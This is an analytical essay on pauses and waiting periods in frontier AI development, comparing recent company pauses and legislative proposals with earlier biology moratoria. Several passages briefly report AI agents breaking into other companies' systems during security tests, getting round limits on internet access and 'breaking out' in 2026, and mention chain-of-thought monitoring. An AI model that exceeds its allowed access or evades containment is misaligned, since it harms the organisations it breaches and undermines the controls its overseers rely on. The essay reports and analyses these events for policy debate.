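If Anthropic finishes training a new Claude on 1 March, its researchers can study the model and use it for safety work until 15 March, but they can't use it to improve the next one. They can presumably continue using the previous Claude, and Claude already contributes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Quartz. So the research can continue under the rule, but for two weeks it goes without whatever advantage the new model would have given over the old one. That advantage could be large if the new model is much better.

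Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his own company's wait is less than a quarter of that minimum. Global News saw this as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei had already argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He can also consistently support a rule for all companies that would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if it followed the rule alone. Still, the gap gives some idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be without a law.

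Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes. Still, that day's trading gives little support to the idea that investors would punish a company for a delay of this size.

The delay will end in January unless Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security, in which case Amodei says the company will extend it. He described the requirement as a "higher standard" than Anthropic had at the time, and the company itself will decide whether it has met that standard. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is more candid than making a pledge and later withdrawing it, but it also means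 Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait without breaking its word.

### Whether anyone outside could tell

The most awkward objection to Anthropic's delay is that outsiders cannot verify it. The public cannot see pretraining until a company releases a model or talks about it, and outsiders did not know that Anthropic had planned to start in November. If the computers had arrived late or the data had not been ready, Anthropic could have described the same delay as a precaution, though there is no evidence that it did. OpenAI's two-week pause in August cannot be verified either, because only OpenAI knew what it would otherwise have trained.

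In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which he called the key step in making any such commitment verifiable. OpenAI promised the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR looked at internal data and interviewed staff before publishing its findings in November. A team with that access could ask to see the original schedule for the next model and the messages in which managers changed it. METR does not appear to have said publicly whether it has asked for these records.

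Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent, but he wrote in thezvi that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and real access is expensive and annoying. That reason is believable, especially when it comes to checking a delay, because plans for the next model are among the things a company most wants to hide from competitors.

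Some weaker evidence also supports Anthropic's account. The company is now publicly listed, so a false statement about its main product could get it into trouble with shareholders and regulators. More than 100 technical staff are changing jobs as part of the effort, and they would know if the account were untrue. Several AI researchers resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised their former employers, so a company could not count on its staff to stay silent. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the delay. However, these pressures would not necessarily expose a company that delayed for several reasons and described them honestly but in the most flattering way.

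OpenAI plans to offer a different kind of evidence by publishing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A long stop in training might appear as a flat stretch in those figures. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture some improvements. Webtekno adds that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

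### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scathing piece about Amodei's proposals. The source is partisan, but release dates are easy to check. The four releases spanned about five weeks, slightly less than Anthropic's delay. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

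Google had reasons for caution similar to its rivals'. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The same month Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. The disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Google does not appear to have responded by announcing a pause in training.

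Google may have strengthened its safeguards without pausing any work or telling anyone, and it had presumably trained some of the released models before the summer, so the releases do not prove that it was careless. Nobody knows whether its precautions were better or worse than those of the companies that announced pauses. Amodei argued that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, and Google has given the public less evidence of doing so than those companies have.

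Meta also disclosed that one of its Muse models got into another company's systems during a security test in August. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, though he suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. The delay applied to the model's launch and, like OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, did not necessarily stop any research.

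Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, carried on when OpenAI stopped in September. It did not announce a matching halt, and by its own account it had been planning to begin pretraining its next model in November. Anthropic could reply that the incidents behind the September stop were OpenAI's and that it had paused some of its own training over the summer. Even the companies that took pauses seriously paused at different times, so no two of the leading developers are known to have stopped the same kind of work together.

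According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards partly so that careful companies do not fall behind. Its rivals could make the same complaint about OpenAI, which has not said publicly whether its September pause is over.

A company that stops testing or training agents can still immediately reduce the danger from its own agents, whatever its rivals do, because the agents that broke out in 2026 belonged to the companies that were testing or training them. It can do much less about the danger that somebody will soon build a far more capable model. OpenAI's September stop was mainly a response to the first danger. Anthropic's six-week delay addresses both, but it will do little about the second if Google and the others keep going.

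The table is current as of early December 2026. The trigger listed for Anthropic's summer pause is inferred from its timing, and the other triggers come from the people who called for or announced each pause.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Who could check | Exit condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Rapid progress in AI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, at every laboratory | Nobody named | At least six months | No leading developer stopped |
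| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards for a model's abilities | Anthropic's own development | Mainly Anthropic | Adequate safeguards | No known pause before Anthropic dropped the pledge |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release, and the largest planned run | OpenAI | Two weeks; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
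| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Probably break-ins during security tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and external hacking tests | Anthropic | None known in advance | Training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents getting round limits on internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear whether it has ended |
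| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic, and METR if it has enough access | January, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied | Still running |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Fear of recursive self-improvement | Use of a new frontier model to develop later ones, except for safety work | Anthropic, and METR if it has enough access | 14 days after training each such model | In force, and Anthropic may change its length |

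## How far the biology pauses are evidence about AI

People who cite the biology pauses in arguments about AI seldom spell out their reasoning. It has two premises:

1. Rival scientists have stopped dangerous work when colleagues asked them to.
2. AI developers are like those scientists in the ways that made stopping possible.

The conclusion is that AI developers could stop too.

If "could" means only that competitors sometimes hold back, the 1974 pause is almost enough to prove the point. But people who want AI companies to pause usually hope for the stronger conclusion that the companies probably would stop if enough respected people asked, which requires the two fields to be closely alike. The first premise is sound enough for 1974 and 2012, since no breach of either pause has come to light. The 2014 pause adds little, because the government was withholding funding as well as asking for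 a pause.

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

In 2015 Grace compared the Asilomar conference with efforts to prepare for dangerous AI and found them fairly similar. In both cases people had to reason about a new kind of risk with little evidence, and a bad enough mistake would have left no chance to learn from it. She also saw two clear differences. The biologists were worried about experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. Eminent biologists also led the effort in their field, whereas AI researchers rarely led the effort to prepare for dangerous AI.

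Both differences have shrunk since then. In September 2026, Amodei warned that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He and Altman run two of the companies whose work they want to slow. But Grace was mainly comparing the risks and the preparations for them, and the incentives to keep going differ much more.

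The most obvious difference is money, because an AI company that stops might lose its customers, while a biologist who kept the 1974 pause might have lost a discovery to a rival. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale in history. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner while trying to catch up with Airbus.

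Companies are sometimes more careful than academic researchers, though. Grace found that companies followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had strong reasons to avoid an accident and more money to spend on safety. But following the guidelines mostly meant buying better equipment and taking more care, which is easier for a company than holding back its main product.

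AI companies sometimes hold back a product. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him and notes that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The size of the loss is Amodei's estimate, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its prospectus.

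States also compete much more openly over AI than they did over gene cloning. The Cold War did not keep Soviet scientists away from Asilomar, and neither superpower had publicly made gene cloning a national contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies now use international competition over AI as an argument against safety rules. OpenAI, for example, told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". When Amodei called for a slowdown the following year, President Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China. Some of Berg's colleagues had doubts, but he does not seem to have faced opposition based on national rivalry.

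AI has fewer actors than biology did, which makes a pause easier to coordinate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, with a handful of American and Chinese developers behind them. Amodei could call the heads of all these companies in a day, whereas Berg needed a public letter to reach people he had never heard of. The number is small partly because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

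The small number of AI developers that a pause would have to cover may grow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers keep getting more capable models out of the same amount of computing. A long pause would therefore have to cover more developers at the end than at the beginning. Something similar happened in the early 1970s, when Mertz's shortcut let more laboratories make recombinant DNA.

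AI training is probably easier to detect in principle than the experiments paused in 1974, but nobody has set up a system for detecting it. A large training run needs buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a flask of altered bacteria looks like any other flask. Scher and colleagues think governments could find training sites by combining supply-chain records, power use, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. However, the need to publish discouraged cheating in 1974, while an AI company can sell a model without disclosing when or how it was trained.

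The last difference is funding. NIH funded most American work on recombinant DNA and could make following the scientists' recommendations a condition of its grants. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, none of whom could do the same alone. The closest these companies have to a common dependency is the chip supply, which a few firms control. In 1974 many biologists had to ask Cohen for his plasmid, and he had signed the letter asking them to wait. Chip makers have not asked AI companies to wait, and their earnings rise when those companies do more training.

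### A simple model of the decision

The small number of AI developers makes a pause easier, but the money at stake makes it harder. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these factors might trade off.

Suppose a laboratory gains B from pausing and loses L if a rival overtakes it, and that q is the chance that at least one rival continues. The laboratory pauses if the gain is larger than the expected loss, or B > qL. Suppose each of its r rivals has a 2% chance of continuing, independently of the others. The chance that they all pause is 0.98^r, so q = 1 − 0.98^r.

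| Rivals | Chance that at least one goes on (q) | Expected loss (qL) if L = 1.5 | Expected loss (qL) if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.14 | 1.92 |
| 39 | 54.5% | 0.82 | 10.9 |

If B is 1, the laboratory pauses whenever the expected loss is below 1. If the loss from being overtaken is only 1.5, it pauses even with 39 rivals, although at least one of them will more likely than not carry on. A flu researcher in 2012 may have been in roughly this position, with other projects to work on and a finished paper to publish. If the loss is 20, the laboratory does not pause with 5 rivals, or even with 3, though it would with 2. Having fewer rivals therefore makes a pause more likely, but if the loss were more than 50, a single rival with a 2% chance of carrying on would be enough to stop the laboratory from pausing.

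The model leaves out several things, and one of these omissions makes it too optimistic about an AI pause. It fixes each rival's chance of continuing at 2%, however much that rival stands to lose. In reality, the rivals are making the same calculation. If all six laboratories stand to lose 20 and reason this way, none of them pauses, and q is close to 100%.

Rivals also don't decide independently. If one company visibly continues, the others have more reason to continue too, and a frightening accident could make several stop at once.

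Other omissions make a pause look harder than it is. The laboratory in the model decides only once, but a real company can resume when it learns that a rival has carried on, so it loses only the ground it gave up before finding out. If early discovery cut the loss from 20 to 2, a laboratory with five rivals would face an expected loss of 0.19 and would pause. Inspection therefore matters even when the inspectors cannot punish anyone.

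The gain also varies. It is larger when a company worries about its own agents than when it fears what a rival may build. Most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster would go to people outside the company, who have no part in its decision.

Companies may also misjudge the gain. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the worry, said he would probably have rationalised it away if his own work had been at stake. AI developers have far more at stake than he would have had.

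### Mirror life

Another approach is to look at the state of a field when its members gave something up, as a columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint did for mirror life in May 2026. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but organisms use only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on the shape of molecules, so mirror bacteria might spread with nothing to stop them.

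In December 2024, scientists from several countries published a paper in *Science* urging their colleagues never to create mirror organisms. According to the column, the paper's lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four leaders of a large US-funded project on mirror cells. The columnist says the halt held because of five conditions, none of which AI meets. The table shows how well these conditions fit the 1974 pause and AI today.

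| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that nobody could contain the harm | No. The signers called the hazard only potential, and some colleagues doubted it | No. Most developers expect to keep their models under control |
| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability | Partly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause | No |
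| The community is small enough to coordinate | Mostly | Disputed. There are many researchers but few leading companies |
| No state has staked its position on getting there first | Apparently, at least in public | No |
| The pioneers will abandon their own work | Only for some months, and only some of it | Only in part. Some companies have delayed work, but none of the leaders has given it up |

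The columnist suspects that if any of the five conditions had been missing, scientists might still be trying to make mirror life. But the 1974 pause seems to have held even though biologists disagreed about the danger and Stanford was already seeking a patent, so the five conditions can't all be necessary for a temporary stop. They may still be necessary for giving up a line of research for good, which is a much bigger sacrifice than Berg asked for.

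Stanford's application also shows that "no commercial money" is too simple a test. A patent application costs little, and hardly any company yet depended on cloned genes for income. A field can probably keep a pause while people are starting to think about profits, but it is a different matter once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, as they had in AI by the time of the 2023 open letter.

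Mirror life is a weak test of restraint. The column appeared less than a year and a half after the paper, and researchers generally thought in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could have broken the promise by finishing one. Adamala and her colleagues made a real sacrifice by giving up a research programme, but no competitor was selling the product a few months later.

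It is also not obvious that AI fails the condition about the size of the research community. AI researchers are numerous, multinational and divided, as the columnist says, but most of them cannot train a frontier model, and the column says that the founders of the laboratories were the people who really mattered. Those founders were in a hurry in 2023. Some of them have asked for a slowdown since the column appeared, so AI has moved a little closer to meeting the condition about pioneers.

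The columnist also objects that a broad AI pause would slow the many sciences that now depend on AI, including the biology that revealed the danger of mirror life. But biologists would keep existing models during a pause in training, and would lose only the improvements that newer models might have brought. The columnist accepts that mirror life may be a useful precedent for narrow areas, such as AI that helps design organisms on its own. That seems right, since companies would lose much less from a ban on one use than from a halt to training.

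### The pauses that never happened

The three main biology cases are all pauses that took effect. A call for restraint that everyone ignores produces no pause, so it doesn't appear on a list of pauses. Grace makes a similar point about Asilomar. Its main actions largely achieved their immediate goals, but she thought this was perhaps to be expected, because people had picked out those actions afterwards for being important.

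Suppose, for example, that scientists have called for restraint twenty times, that three of the calls led to pauses that held, and that most of their colleagues ignored the other seventeen. Someone who studies only the pauses will find that all of them held, but a better starting estimate of the chance that the next call will lead to a lasting pause is three in twenty.

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of attempts at voluntary restraint, but some of the failures are well known. In 1939, physicists tried to keep their results on nuclear fission from Germany, but a group in Paris published anyway. Grace reports that scientists later tried a process like Asilomar for stem cells, apparently without success. Baltimore and Berg think such conferences suit scientific questions, and the stem cell dispute was mainly about non-scientific ones. The 2023 AI letter also belongs on the list.

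The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 is the most instructive failure, because some of the scientists behind the recombinant DNA pause had called for restraint here too. In 2015 a group of scientists and lawyers that included Berg and Baltimore strongly discouraged anyone from editing human embryos to produce children. Later that year the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

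Fountain's headline says that gene-editing scientists slowed down for safety. That is true of nearly all of them, but a single researcher was enough to produce the outcome they wanted to avoid. He needed only common laboratory tools and the help of a fertility clinic, not a large budget. Several American scientists knew something of his plans but did not make them public. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may discourage others but came too late to prevent the births.

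He Jiankui did not strictly break a pause. The 2015 statements set no dates and asked nobody to sign anything, and expert advice in the following years allowed for carefully supervised trials. A proper moratorium might not have worked better, because he expected fame for being first and a moratorium would not have reduced that.

In one respect, a pause on AI should be easier to maintain than the pauses in biology, because an individual with a modest laboratory cannot secretly train a frontier model, at least for now. But the births of gene-edited babies show that a pause may achieve little, even if most researchers comply, when one actor can do the harm alone.

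Selection also leaves out successes, because the most private restraint goes unrecorded. Berg put off his own experiment in 1971 without a public appeal, and outsiders know about it mainly because of what he did later. Other researchers must have dropped dangerous ideas without telling anyone. These missing cases show that scientists can restrain themselves, but they are probably weaker evidence than the missing failures of how rivals respond to a public call for a pause.

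### Making restraint less costly

The people now calling for an AI slowdown mostly accept that goodwill will not be enough. They want to reduce what a company loses by pausing, or make it harder for its rivals to continue development.

A company can protect itself by promising to pause only if its rivals do. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, which called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. In the model, this condition nearly eliminates the loss from pausing, but the pause begins only if everyone agrees. If each rival had a 2% chance of refusing, all of them would agree about 90% of the time with five rivals and about 45% of the time with 39. The real odds are surely worse, since Google has announced no pause in training and Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry does not need one. A company serious about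 such a promise could require agreement only from the rivals close enough to overtake it.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a more specific trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test would set off a pause that other developers would join. This would deal with the vagueness of "if everyone else stops", because developers would agree in advance on what counts as a reason to stop, but it would also give them a strong motive to argue about the tests.

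In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, his main objection to a pause would be that others might not join. Mowshowitz presumes he would say no, which would mean that even a perfect agreement among rivals would not persuade him to stop indefinitely.

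AI companies also face a legal obstacle that the biologists, including the 39 flu researchers who signed a joint statement, did not. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, The Indian Express reports. He presumably means competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

Reputation was much of the reason scientists kept to the 1974 pause, and Amodei hopes it can have some influence on AI companies now. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. thezvi quotes him as saying that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems likely to spread practices that require little sacrifice. A rival that loses a few engineers might publish a safety report to get them back,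 but it would hardly give up a year of progress.

Embedded evaluators would reduce the need for trust. These are independent experts to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access. Diario TI reports that Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. He wants the evaluators to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Nobody had this job in any of the biology pauses. Cook-Deegan's account of the 1977 breach at UCSF shows why such evaluators might help, because a department head and a senior NIH official kept that breach to themselves for months.

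Evaluators can check only the companies that let them in. Even if OpenAI knew that Anthropic had stopped training, it would still have to worry about Google. The arrangement would work much better if a law required it of every frontier company, as Amodei now proposes.

### A common limit on capability

In a post of 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a ceiling instead of a pause on a fixed date. Developers would commit to not crossing common limits until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which developers look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

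He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer shows the model text it has not seen before and records the probability it gave to each word or piece of a word that came next. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from tests on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

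If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. A score of 0.70 would correspond to about 2.0 options. Small changes in the score can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do, so a limit set slightly too high might be of little use.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that Pachocki extrapolated the 0.68 to 0.70 range from earlier models and does not know which abilities would appear there. The range is not the ceiling he wants. He did not name a first limit, and no other developer is reported to have agreed to one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* quotes Altman, who backed the idea, as calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

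A ceiling of this kind has one advantage over the definitions in the biology pauses, which is that developers can measure perplexity throughout training and stop as they approach the limit. Flu researchers could not know how well a new virus would spread until they had made it. But Pachocki concedes that a model can become more capable by reasoning at greater length, without any fall in perplexity, and that one company's 0.75 may not match another's. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build something that its rivals thought the limit ruled out, much as a biologist could observe the 1974 pause while putting animal genes into bacteria.

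The proposal also has no means of enforcement. UA.News notes that OpenAI has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding. Under his plan, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later frontier models. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he proposes no figures for those levels and would let the agency set them.

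A law requiring a pause would change American companies' incentives, because each would know that the others had to wait too. Unlike the 2014 funding pause, it would apply regardless of who paid for the research. The closest precedent in biology is probably the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, which, unlike the voluntary pauses, bound every recombinant DNA laboratory in the city.

The wait would slow progress less than it may appear to, because researchers could keep using the previous model, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule. But the wait would apply again after each large advance, so a company that made two in a year would spend 120 to 180 days of that year without the help of its newest model. That could slow AI research considerably if AI models become its main source of progress, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

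Officials would have to decide what "much more capable" means and where safety work ends. Tech Trenches doubts that a company can be trusted to set that boundary for itself, as Anthropic now does under its own 14-day rule. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, so a company could describe the same project either way. NIH's ruling on the EcoHealth grant depended on a similar question of definition, and NIH officials largely accepted what the applicant told them.

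Mowshowitz has a related worry about the safety reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He writes on thezvi that Anthropic has already shown it will submit one document to satisfy a law and keep a different one "for real". If so, a company could meet every legal requirement without changing how it works. Embedded evaluators might notice if they had enough access.

Congress may also be too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Straits Times expects the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections to bring more scrutiny of technology companies, but Trump opposes broad restrictions. The main attraction of a voluntary pause is still that researchers can stop without anyone's permission, as biologists did in 1974.

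### Rivals abroad

A common objection to all these plans is that China would keep developing AI. Amodei, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

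On these figures, the objection is strong against a long American pause but weak against a short one. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, so a company could stop for that long and remain ahead, unless it did so repeatedly. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models, which might allow a somewhat longer slowdown.

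Abiri doubts that the lead is worth much. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. This is a good reply to people who think speed will keep America permanently ahead, but it is less convincing to those who believe the first country to build a self-improving AI will gain a decisive advantage, because a lead of a few months might then be enough.

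Scher and colleagues would remove the problem by getting China to agree. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing and require approval for somewhat smaller ones. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could let developers make progress without larger runs. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce, since researchers can come up with ideas without using any chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

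The biology pauses offer little guidance on AI. Their organisers reached scientists in many countries but never had to get two hostile governments to give up something both badly wanted. Judging by the Soviet germ weapons programme, a government that wants a technology for its security will not stop pursuing it because scientists ask.

### Who would write the rules

The other common objection is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere. He may well be right, but a sincere company can still prefer rules that benefit it.

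Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made the same complaint about Amodei's latest plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks only rich laboratories could afford the lawyers needed to comply, so they could shut out new competitors. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small firm like Le Pogam's would probably be exempt. A newcomer would have to comply once it became a serious competitor, which is also when its models might become dangerous. A rule that bound only the current leaders would leave out newcomers, the same kind of gap that worried people about private laboratories in the 1970s.

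The leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gave critics some evidence in October 2026. UA.News reports that one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including whether it would override state laws. Amodei now says that states should be free to set stricter rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious of the companies because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters distrust the industry.

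The scientists at Asilomar also wrote rules for their own work, and those rules were stricter than the danger required. Their experience therefore does not support the idea that insiders always go easy on themselves. But none of them was trying to keep a competitor out of a market. Amodei's decision to leave the capability levels to an agency would reduce Anthropic's direct influence, but the agency would still need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies it would regulate.
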